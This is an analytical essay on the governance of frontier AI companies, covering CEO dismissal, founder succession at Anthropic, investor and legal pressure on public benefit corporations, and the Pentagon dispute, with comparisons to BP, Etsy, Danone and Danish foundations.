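One proposal is for a chief executive to promise in advance not to fight removal and to ask the same of staff. The promise would be most useful if made publicly and while relations with the board were good. It would not be legally binding, and a chief executive who believed the board was endangering the company might break it in good faith. But it could still change what employees expect of one another. In the invented example, persuading one loyal employee to stay is enough to stop the exodus. A chief executive who refused to make the promise would also give the board useful information.

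The board could also prepare for a dismissal by keeping its own lawyers and investigators, agreeing on a successor who is willing to serve, and having an explanation ready for staff on the first day. It could decide in advance how to investigate a chief executive, so that opening an inquiry would not look like a coup. These steps would take little effort compared with the damage of a failed dismissal, but they would not overcome opposition from staff who had heard the evidence and still preferred the old leader.

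Contracts are unlikely to limit the staff's outside options much. Under California law, companies mostly cannot bar employees from joining a competitor. A company could ask its main investors to agree not to recruit its staff as a group during a leadership dispute, but competition law might limit such agreements, and other laboratories could still hire them.

A board might find it easier to block a single release than to dismiss the chief executive. If dismissal is its only power, it has to put the whole company at risk to stop one model. An order to hold back a model, which OpenAI's safety committee can now give, leaves the staff and the chief executive in their jobs. Staff would have less reason to revolt over a delay of a few weeks, although a long one could still threaten the value of their shares.

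Ben & Jerry's also shows how this approach can fail. Its guardians had the right to block certain decisions, but Unilever appointed the chief executive, ran the business and bypassed them. An AI company's managers could similarly obey an order not to release a model publicly but still give it to a few large customers, so the order would also need to cover private access and internal use.

During the week of OpenAI's crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. TIME reported one reason: even directors chosen by Anthropic's trust owe duties to stockholders, so they probably could not act as drastically. This reassured people who feared another sudden dismissal, but it also suggested to anyone relying on the trust that its directors might be unable to remove a chief executive if doing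 so put the company at risk.

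## Whether safety commitments would survive a change of leadership

Sam Altman lost his job for only four days, too short to show what a different chief executive would have done with OpenAI's promises. None of the other four companies has had a lasting, contested change of chief executive either. The closest case is Alphabet, which Larry Page handed to Sundar Pichai in an orderly succession in December 2019, eighteen months after Google promised not to build AI for weapons. The promise lasted another five years. But Pichai already ran Google when Google made the promise, and Page and Sergey Brin kept their votes, so the handover changed little about who controlled the company.

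The other evidence is indirect. Some companies have written down who takes control when a leader leaves, other industries have had many more successions, and AI companies have dropped several promises without changing leaders.

### What happens when Anthropic's founders leave

Anthropic has published the most detailed succession rules of the five. Most of them concern the Founder LLC, through which the founders cast 50.1% of general votes. That majority lets them elect the three directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose. According to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*, the LLC's seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, and any four of them can direct the vote. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member.

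Founders lose their membership in the Founder LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a copy of a Reuters story. That list does not obviously cover a founder whom the board dismisses as chief executive without alleging misconduct. If it doesn't, Dario Amodei could lose his job but keep his say over the founders' share. With three allies in the Founder LLC, he could also keep his board seat.

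Departures would at first concentrate the founders' power in fewer people. Directing the share's votes takes a majority of the remaining members, which is three people when five are left and two when three are left. If the last three included both Amodeis, the siblings could cast 50.1% of the general votes. The share disappears only after the Founder LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

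The table shows who would elect each director if five founders left one after another and nobody replaced them. The column on the period before the listing comes from loops, and the last column combines the accounts of Lichtenberg and KSL.

| Seats on the board | Before the listing | While at least three founders remain | After the founders' share ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general seats | Common shareholders elected two directors, and preferred shareholders one | The founders, through their share | Class A shareholders |
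| Three of the trust's seats | The trust | The trust | The trust |
| The trust's fourth, "designated" seat | The trust | The trust, though employees can block a change if the nominating committee objects | The trust, subject to the same check if it still applies |

The fifth departure would start the 90 days, during which the last two founders would presumably have to agree on how to vote, or the share would follow the public's votes. They might also be able to stop the countdown. Reuters said the count covers co-founders "or their successors", so the arrangement could last beyond all seven founders if they can choose those successors. The phrase would matter much less if it covers only something like a founder's estate.

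Once the share ended, Class A shareholders would gain three seats but not a majority. Amazon and Google would still have no general vote. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That seems right as long as the trust keeps all four of its seats filled, which it failed to do for several months in 2026.

The end of the founders' share would also split the directors into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, with one group elected each year. If each group included one of the three general seats, an investor who won every contest would need three annual meetings to take them all, and would still be one vote short of a majority. Delaware law also usually prevents shareholders from removing directors of such a board mid-term without cause. These rules would protect a safety commitment from a sudden takeover by investors, but they would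 also protect directors who had let a new chief executive abandon it, unless the trust had chosen those directors and was willing to remove them.

The trust would therefore become more important as the founders left, but its own membership has changed much faster. All seven founders are still at Anthropic, while only Neil "Buddy" Shah remains of the first five trustees, whom the company named in 2023. Zinner explains that trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, and that they must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone new. Weinberg, a reporter for The Information, wrote that trustees often attend board meetings and earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Attending meetings should help them judge directors without relying on the founders. Their pay doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price, but it gives them a reason to stay on good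 terms with the colleagues who decide whether to reappoint them.

None of these rules commits the next chief executive to a particular promise. The board would choose that person. If the founders' three directors disagreed with the trust's other three, the director in the designated seat would decide. The new chief executive could propose a weaker safety framework, which the board could approve after consulting the trust.

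### Succession at OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX

Sam Altman has no special shares in OpenAI, so control of the company does not depend on his staying. Directors appointed by the OpenAI Foundation would choose his successor, and the memorandum with California's attorney general would still bind the company. The new chief executive would also inherit Altman's power to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI is therefore the company where a succession would best show how much safety depends on the leader and how much on the structure, because the leader could change while the structure stayed almost the same.

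Zuckerberg can keep control of Meta after leaving his job, and can pass that control on. Facebook warned in its 2012 listing prospectus that if he controlled the company when he died, control might pass to a successor he chose. In 2016 Facebook proposed converting his ten-vote shares into ordinary ones if he left its leadership. It tied this rule to a plan to issue new non-voting shares, which would have let him sell stock and stay in control. Shareholders sued over the plan, and in 2017 Facebook dropped both the new shares and the conversion rule.

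Musk's extra votes at SpaceX lapse only when his shares change hands, so he too could retire as chief executive and still choose his successor. Reuters contrasted this concentration of power with Anthropic's seven-member group. A group is better placed to handle a succession because if one member dies or leaves, several others still know why the company made its promises. At SpaceX, control of the AI division could pass to someone whose views on safety are unknown outside the family.

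A founder who keeps control after stepping down might stop an impatient successor from dropping an old safety commitment, but could just as easily stop a more careful successor from making a new one.

### What new chief executives do elsewhere

Other industries show more directly how a new leader treats existing commitments. In *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions* (1995), the economist Michael Weisbach found that companies were more likely to sell an unsuccessful acquisition around the time their chief executive changed than at other times. This was true whether the old chief executive had resigned or had retired on schedule. The chief executive who made an acquisition may be reluctant to admit that it was a mistake, but a successor has no such reason to defend it.

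An AI company's new leader could view an expensive safety promise with the same detachment as a predecessor's bad acquisition. That detachment is useful for reconsidering the acquisition, but a promise meant to hold under pressure is credible partly because the leader who made it is reluctant to back down. The company loses that reluctance when the leader leaves.

A successor's values also matter. In *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013) judged the politics of 249 American chief executives by their political donations in the ten years before they took the job. Companies led by chief executives who had given mainly to Democrats did more on social responsibility, particularly when they were powerful. These leaders kept up such programmes even after poor financial results, while those who had given mainly to Republicans expanded them only when the company was doing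 well.

The donations came before the appointment, so the company's later record could not have influenced them. This approach therefore avoids the circular reasoning of judging Musk's values by what xAI did, but it doesn't remove the problem that boards tend to choose chief executives who share their aims. American party loyalty is also a poor guide to views on AI safety, which has supporters and opponents in both parties.

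Hubbard, Christensen and Graffin (2017) found in *Higher Highs and Lower Lows* that past spending on social responsibility made a chief executive's dismissal more likely when financial results were poor, and less likely when they were good. Boards may approve of such spending until results are poor, then see it as a distraction. If AI companies follow this pattern, cautious leaders are most likely to be dismissed when money is short, and their safety commitments would then depend on a successor with instructions to fix the finances.

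Commitments can fare much better when the succession is orderly. Paul Polman, who had made sustainability central to Unilever's strategy, retired at the end of 2018, and Alan Jope, who had worked there for three decades, took over. Within a year Jope had added a promise to halve the company's use of new plastic by 2025. Hein Schumacher, who was hired from outside in 2023, replaced that promise in 2024 with a 30% cut by 2026. By then the activist investor Nelson Peltz had joined the board and the original deadline was close, so Schumacher's arrival is only one possible reason for the weaker target.

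### How BP abandoned its climate targets

The oil company BP changed its climate targets in a similar way, but enough of the steps were public to show their order. Bernard Looney became chief executive in February 2020 and promised net zero emissions by 2050. In August he added a much more demanding target, to cut oil and gas production by 40% from its 2019 level by 2030. Few large oil companies had promised to shrink their main business.

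| Date | What happened | Planned production in 2030 (million barrels of oil equivalent a day) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Looney promises a 40% cut | About 1.5 |
| February 2023 | Looney reduces the cut to 25% | About 2.0 |
| September 2023 | Looney resigns, and finance chief Murray Auchincloss takes over | About 2.0 |
| October 2024 | Reuters reports that BP has given up the target for cutting output | No new figure |
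| February 2025 | News emerges that the activist investor Elliott has a stake; later that month BP announces higher oil and gas spending | 2.3 to 2.5 |

People often attribute BP's shift back toward oil and gas to a new chief executive and an aggressive investor, and both mattered at the end. The chief executive, Auchincloss, said that BP had gone "too far, too fast". He raised planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and cut planned investment in the energy transition by more than $5 billion a year. The investor, Elliott, had built a stake of almost 5% and wanted better returns.

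But the retreat started two years earlier, under Looney, who had made the promise. Planned production for 2030 rose by about 0.5 million barrels a day under him and by another 0.3 to 0.5 million under Auchincloss, so at least half of the increase came before the change of leader. The promise had become far more expensive to keep because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sent energy prices up in 2022, and BP had just reported its highest annual profit.

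Looney's departure is useful evidence because it had nothing to do with climate policy. He resigned after admitting that he had not been fully open with the board about past relationships with colleagues. His successor was an insider who had worked on the original strategy. If BP had been committed to the target as an institution, this change of leadership should have had little effect on it. Yet according to Reuters, the company had abandoned the target about a year later, before Elliott's stake became public. About 88% of shareholder votes had backed BP's climate plan in 2022, but the vote did not commit shareholders or the board to the plan.

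Two other oil companies help separate the causes of BP's retreat. Shell weakened its 2030 target for carbon intensity in March 2024, fourteen months after Wael Sawan became chief executive. Equinor, which is two-thirds owned by the Norwegian state, dropped its goal of putting half of its investment into renewables and low-carbon projects in February 2025. Anders Opedal, the chief executive who had set that goal, was still in charge, and the state's large holding meant he had little to fear from an activist investor. All three companies retreated while the economics of oil and renewable energy were changing, so a new leader probably affected how far and how fast BP retreated more than whether it did.

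AI companies may be under even more pressure than BP to retreat from their commitments, since rivals release new models every few months. But BP needed oil revenue to survive, while a company like Anthropic can delay a model and still sell its earlier ones.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI broke one of its most specific safety promises without changing its chief executive. In July 2023 it created a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", for use over the next four years.

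OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured, so the team's share would shrink as the total grew. If OpenAI had 100 units when it made the promise, the team would be due 20. If the total then tripled every year, those 20 units would be about 7% of it after one year and 2% after two. Spreading them over four years would reduce the share further. OpenAI never published a schedule or a total, so outsiders could not work out how much the team was due in any given month.

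In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing about half a dozen sources, reported that month that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike joined Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over some of the team's work, followed three months later.

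Altman ran OpenAI throughout, so a change of chief executive could not have caused the failure. But the promise lost its most senior supporter after Altman's return in November 2023, when Sutskever lost his board seat and largely stopped working at the company. Sutskever's resignation is weaker evidence of a broken promise than Leike's, since Sutskever says he left to pursue a new idea of his own.

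A commitment can therefore depend on someone below the chief executive, which makes it more fragile than it looks. Senior researchers change jobs more often than founders do, and shareholders don't vote on their replacements. A promise to spend money or computing power is particularly easy to abandon, because a manager can refuse one request at a time without announcing that the promise has been dropped. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by reporting the team's share to the board each quarter or letting an auditor publish it.

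### Promises that changed under the same leader

Frontier AI companies have weakened, dropped or failed to keep safety commitments at least eight times since 2023, including the broken promise on computing power. The table leaves out missed deadlines and late safety reports.

| Date | Company | What changed | Chief executive | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2024 | OpenAI | Did not provide the promised 20% of computing power | Sam Altman | Not known |
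| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy | Sam Altman | Not known |
| May 2024 | xAI | Gave up its status as a benefit corporation | Elon Musk | Not known, though Musk controlled the company |
| February 2025 | Google | Removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Sundar Pichai | Not known; Demis Hassabis and James Manyika announced it |
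| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar ones | Sam Altman | Not known |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, shortly before a release that triggered it | Dario Amodei | The board, after consulting the trust, under the company's policy |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its general promise to pause | Dario Amodei | The board, after consulting the trust, under the company's policy |
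| April 2026 | Meta | Replaced "stop development" with a weaker rule for the most dangerous models | Mark Zuckerberg | Not known |

The entries differ greatly in importance. Narrowing a security standard affects one kind of threat, while Anthropic's promise to pause had been central to its whole policy.

All eight changes happened under the same leader who was running the company when it made the promise, so keeping a trusted leader is not enough to ensure that a company keeps its promises. The last column offers little reassurance about structure either. Anthropic's policy names the bodies that must consider a change, and the company went ahead both times. For the other six changes, outsiders don't know whether anyone independent had a chance to object.

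A change of leader may still make a difference. None of these companies had a lasting change of chief executive in this period, so any reversal had to happen under the existing one. The table shows that promises can fail without a succession, but not how many more would fail after one.

The list also favours companies that promise little. Anthropic appears twice partly because it published detailed rules that outsiders could compare from one version to the next. A company that had never promised to pause could not be listed for dropping that promise. Some reversals have probably gone unnoticed. *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020 and found that 9% had missed their targets and another 31% had stopped mentioning them. The news media covered only three of the failures.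 AI companies attract much more attention, but a private budget for safety research could still disappear without outsiders noticing.

Even a real succession might not quickly show whether safety commitments depend on the leader. Eight reversals at five companies in about three and a half years is roughly one per company every two years. If reversals came at random at that rate, a company would have about a 39% chance of at least one in any year. If a new chief executive doubled the rate, the chance in the first year would rise to about 63%. That is only about 1.6 times as high, so a reversal in that year would be weak evidence that the new leader had raised the risk.

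We would learn more from which promise the new leader dropped than from whether any promise changed. If Amodei's successor cancelled a training delay like the one Anthropic announced in November, while competitors, investors and the law stayed much the same, it would be hard to explain the cancellation by anything but the change of leader.

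## Whether safety commitments would survive investor pressure

Elliott helped turn BP back toward oil while owning less than 5% of its shares. Investors may also be able to push a frontier AI company to release a model sooner or weaken a safeguard without holding a majority, because voting is only one of five ways they can apply pressure.

### Five channels of pressure

| Channel | How it could weaken a safety commitment | Does founder control close it? |
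|---|---|---|
| Votes | Shareholders pass proposals the company opposes | Yes at Meta and SpaceX, and at Anthropic while most of its founders agree |
| Board seats | Investors elect directors who want faster releases | Mostly; at Anthropic the founders and the trust fill all seven seats |
| Funding conditions | Investors hold back money until the company meets a target | No |
| Lawsuits | Shareholders claim that directors neglected or misled them | No |
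| Staff pay | A delay lowers the share price, and employees lose money | No |

OpenAI has no controlling founder, but the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors closes the first two channels in much the same way.

Anthropic's biggest business partners cannot apply pressure through general shareholder votes. Zinner names seven companies that bought stock privately at the listing, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, and all seven received shares that carry no general vote. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

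The partners have more influence through their contracts. Rijo reports that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and deployed its chips. If a long safety delay made Anthropic miss a revenue target, it could lose funding even if no investor complained. Zinner points out that there is no evidence that a supplier has used such rights to pressure the company.

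The listing weakened this channel of investor pressure. Google bought $10 billion of stock, which reduced its remaining conditional funding from $20 billion to $10 billion, and AMD paid $2.5 billion before the relevant milestones were met. Anthropic now has that money whatever happens to its revenue.

The listing probably strengthened the pressure because staff are partly paid in equity. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each, so a 10% fall in the share price would cut the average holding by more than $4 million on paper. Most employees presumably own much less than that average, but they can now see every day how a decision has affected their savings. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions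 hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company.

Wealth could also make staff more independent. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and someone who has sold several million dollars of stock can afford to resign over a dangerous release.

### What Delaware law requires of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their boards must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public purpose. Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight each should get. A board could therefore delay a model for six months or release it the next day, and in either case say it had balanced all three.

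Courts would rarely disagree with a board about how to balance safety and profit. Under the statute, directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. This protects a careless board as much as it protects a cautious one from shareholders who wanted more profit.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares in an unlisted company, or the lesser of 2% and $2 million of stock in a listed one. At Anthropic's closing price on 20 November, 2% of the company was worth tens of billions of dollars, so going public reduced the value of the stock needed to sue by a factor of more than 10,000.

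The lower threshold helps both investors who want faster releases and those who want slower ones. A charity worried about AI could buy about 22,500 shares and sue over a reckless decision, although if it sued on the company's behalf, it would usually need to have owned stock when the board made that decision. Few people have tried anything like this, and there is almost no case law on the balancing duty.

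The public cannot sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's (PBC's) duty to balance profit against other interests. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of their interest in the public benefit. If an AI model helped criminals shut down a hospital, the patients might be able to sue the company for negligence, but they could not sue the directors for failing to balance their interests against profit. Without this limit, directors would face lawsuits over every release from people who wanted opposite things, because almost anyone could claim an interest in "the long-term benefit of humanity". No attorney general supervises a PBC's purpose as one supervises a charity's, so in practice the duty to the public depends on stockholders choosing to enforce it.

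Shareholders can also abandon the public benefit purpose. Since 2020, a Delaware PBC has needed only board approval and a simple majority of the voting stock, rather than two-thirds, to become an ordinary corporation. Anthropic's founders could presumably supply that majority alone, but the board would have to propose the change, and the trust elects most of the board.

The law requires the company to report to stockholders every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it does not require an independent audit. Anthropic plans to report every year. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* measures progress against five goals, the first being to solve the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with commentary from the trust. The goals are sensible, but Anthropic chose them and wrote the assessment.

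### Anthropic's kill switch

A shareholder majority would threaten Anthropic's safety commitments much more if it could also get rid of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A provision in the trust's terms makes this possible, but accounts of how it works differ.

Before Anthropic listed, dissolving the trust reportedly took 85% of the ordinary shareholders' votes. NPR reports that it now takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights. These may be two separate routes, or Anthropic may have replaced the first with the second when it listed.

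Under either rule, outside investors would find it very hard to end the trust without the founders' help, at least for now. The founders own between 13% and 18% of the ordinary voting stock, depending on how one counts the company's shares. If they all opposed ending the trust, the other shareholders would have to be almost unanimous to reach 85%, and might fall short even if they all agreed. That protection would disappear if the founders gave away 80% of their shares, because they would then have less than 4% of the ordinary votes. The rule that NPR describes is more durable because it doesn't depend on how much stock the founders own, and a single founder can block the change.

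Neither rule offers the same protection if the founders want to end the trust. If the majority vote NPR describes includes their special share, they already have 50.1% and need no other votes. If it includes only ordinary stock, they need roughly 40% of the other shareholders' votes. Those votes might not be hard to find, since many investors would expect higher profits without the trust.

Anthropic made the trust agreement public on 26 October by filing it with the prospectus, less than three weeks after loops had called for its publication. That should eventually settle the question. Secrecy is now a bigger problem in the supplier contracts. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity figures tied to Amazon's, so outsiders can't work out how long a delay would have to last before it put that money at risk.

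The published agreement also limits who can enforce it. According to Sharma, an outside investor or group needs at least 10% of the relevant votes, and must have held them continuously for at least a year and keep them until the lawsuit ends. At November's prices, that stake would be worth at least tens of billions of dollars. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can enforce the agreement without meeting these requirements. If all of them ignored a breach, only a coalition of very large investors could sue, and such investors are unlikely to do so for a stronger trust.

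KSL also reports that if the trust's special share ever passes to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors must still follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This preserves the balancing duty, but that duty is much weaker than the power to choose the directors.

### Money in exchange for a new structure

OpenAI's investors have already tested whether they can use funding to change a mission guardian's powers. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let them take the money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could cut it to $20 billion if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of the year.

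The investors' main complaint was that OpenAI had capped their individual profits, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

| | Before | OpenAI's plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary stock with no cap | Ordinary stock with no cap |
| Who controls the company | The nonprofit's board | The new PBC | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the PBC's directors |
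| What the nonprofit owns | Everything above the caps | Shares at a value set by advisers | 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| Safety decisions | The nonprofit's board | No special rule announced | Directors consider only the mission, and the SSC can halt a release |

Investors got the uncapped returns they wanted, and SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion in December 2025, but the nonprofit kept control of the company. In December 2024, OpenAI had proposed ending that control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general also obtained the rules on safety decisions, and Delaware's attorney general secured advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

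The nonprofit gave up the most in the future OpenAI was founded to prepare for, one in which AI transforms the economy. Suppose the caps on returns add up to $500 billion. If the company is worth $600 billion, the nonprofit gets $100 billion under the old rules and $156 billion with a 26% stake. If AI transforms the economy and the company is worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $4.5 trillion under the old rules but only $1.3 trillion with the 26% stake, before counting its right to extra shares.

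The new stake also changes the Foundation's incentives. A $100 billion fall in OpenAI's value now costs the Foundation $26 billion that it could have spent on good causes. Its directors might sincerely conclude that delaying a model would harm their charitable work more than it would improve safety. The company's directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, which helps to limit this problem, but anyone who sits on both boards will still know how much money a delay could cost the Foundation.

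This episode is fairly strong evidence that investors can reshape a company's structure when it needs their money, and that state officials can limit the change. It is weaker evidence of the strength of OpenAI's own board, which first agreed to a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The officials had power over the deal only because OpenAI's parent was a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so if its founders and investors agreed to weaken the trust, no attorney general would have the same grounds to intervene.

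OpenAI may soon have public shareholders. NPR reports that the company filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 to list its shares, and that Sam Altman said in September that it had delayed those plans.

### Anthropic's first shareholders

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion from the public offering alone. According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors.

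These buyers had plenty of warning that safety might reduce their returns. Sharma notes that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic tests each model before release and may then delay it, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The company also warned that its safeguards might prove inadequate. These warnings inform investors and also help Anthropic in court, because someone who read them before buying shares will struggle to argue that a delay was unexpected.

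Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus nevertheless plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make it sound like a normal company. In a speech on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that models were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." This is a much stronger promise than the prospectus makes, but it carries less legal weight because courts usually treat such broad statements by executives as too vague to sue over.

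Investors bought Anthropic's shares readily. The shares opened at $111.50 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and closed the next day at $88.91, still 7% above the offer price of $83. The investment bank Needham recommended buying them and set a target of $150 (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026).

These prices are weak evidence of how investors view safety commitments. American share indexes hit seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), and investors may have bought the stock because they expected the safety promises to cost little. An unexpected delay would be a better test. The closest example so far is the six-week training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, but that is short, and other news about AI companies soon followed.

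Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch, and we can do this roughly for Anthropic using public figures. Its contracts require payments of $70.7 billion in the year after 30 September, mostly for computing power, or about $17.4 billion every 90 days. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales after fees. That would cover the contract payments for around 20 months without any revenue, though not salaries or other running costs. Anthropic could also keep selling its existing models while it delayed a new one, so it can afford a 90-day delay.

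Anthropic's position is less comfortable in the longer term because its financial commitments total roughly $900 billion over many years, more than 13 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can meet them only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep providing money. Amodei was right that the listing put the company in a stronger position to wait, but it has also signed contracts on the assumption that it won't have to wait long.

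### Companies owned by foundations

Listed public benefit corporations offer little guidance on how Anthropic might behave under investor pressure. ABC News cites the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic. Denmark has a longer record of large companies whose owners were meant to resist short-term investors. Foundations control several of its biggest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

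Economists call a foundation that controls a company an industrial foundation. Usually the company's founder has donated a controlling stake to the foundation, which has no owners and a charter that is very hard to change. In 2018 Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and three co-authors compared Danish foundation-owned companies with others. The foundations kept their shares for longer, and the companies replaced their managers less often and relied less on debt. Earlier work by Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others. Thomsen and Christa Børsting also found that these companies had better reputations and kept their workers longer.

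These results suggest that a company can compete for decades without ordinary shareholders in control. However, selection is again a problem, because founders are more likely to donate a healthy company than a failing one. Stability also doesn't guarantee caution, since a foundation that rarely replaces managers might be slow to remove a reckless one.

Research by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen bears more directly on AI companies. They measured "managerial distance", the separation between a foundation's board and the managers of the company it owns. Companies with more distance performed better, perhaps because a separate board can judge managers more objectively. By this measure, Anthropic's trust is better designed than the OpenAI Foundation, because its trustees do not sit on the company's board, while most of the Foundation's directors sat on both boards after the restructuring. But the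 study measured financial performance, and a safety overseer also needs inside information, which distance can cut off.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, Danish foundations own large economic stakes in their companies and rely on the dividends for income. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77% of its votes. After the company lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs and its shares slumped, the foundation demanded a faster overhaul of the board than the directors wanted. In October 2025 the chair and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. A foundation that depends on a company's profits can be as impatient as any other investor, and the OpenAI Foundation faces this risk too.

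### Etsy and Danone

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had no guardian or controlling founder when it listed in 2015. It had promised to serve sellers, staff and the environment as well as shareholders, and held B Corp certification, a private label for companies that meet social and environmental standards. In May 2017 the hedge fund black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2% of the shares, publicly criticised Etsy's high spending and poor returns. Etsy announced almost at once that it was replacing its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and within two months decided to cut more than a fifth of its staff.

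Later in 2017, Etsy let its B Corp certification lapse rather than become a public benefit corporation, as it would have had to do to stay certified. In 2018 it raised sellers' transaction fee from 3.5% to 5%. By the end of that year its shares were worth about four times as much as before the activist investors' campaign.

The activist fund never had to win a shareholder vote, because other large investors had recently bought in and the board could see that its critics might find plenty of support. Under Anthropic's structure, a fund with a 2% stake could not have made this threat credibly. Etsy's new management dropped several expensive commitments but kept others that helped the brand or were cheap. In 2019 it also began to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries.

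The French food company Danone had stronger legal protection. In June 2020 its shareholders voted by more than 99% to make it a *société à mission*, a French company with social and environmental goals in its charter. An independent body must check its progress towards those goals, which Delaware does not require of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Emmanuel Faber, the chair and chief executive, had championed the change.

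Nine months later the board removed Faber from both jobs. Danone's sales and share price had lagged behind those of rivals during the pandemic, and the investment firms Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, which held only small stakes, had campaigned for new leadership. Faber had also lost the support of some directors, so the campaign was not the only cause of his removal. Danone kept its mission status under his successor.

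Danone kept its structure after its leader left, but its charter could not stop the board from choosing a successor who would apply it less ambitiously. An AI company could likewise keep its public benefit purpose while its next chief executive shortened every safety test.

Neither company sold anything as dangerous as a frontier AI model. Cutting a few weeks of testing at an AI company could harm people who had no part in the decision, whereas keeping Faber for a few more months would have cost Danone's shareholders some money. In both campaigns, investors had tolerated the company's mission until financial results disappointed them, and that timing may be more relevant to AI companies. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, so its shareholders have not yet had that reason to complain.

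## Whether safety commitments would survive government coercion

In early 2026 the American government tested whether Anthropic would keep a safety commitment at great expense, which shareholders have not yet done. The Pentagon told the company to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models or be excluded from government work. Anthropic refused, and in early December it was still fighting the consequences in court.

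### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute, notes that Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

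In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

The company had different reasons for the two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. Better models could remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

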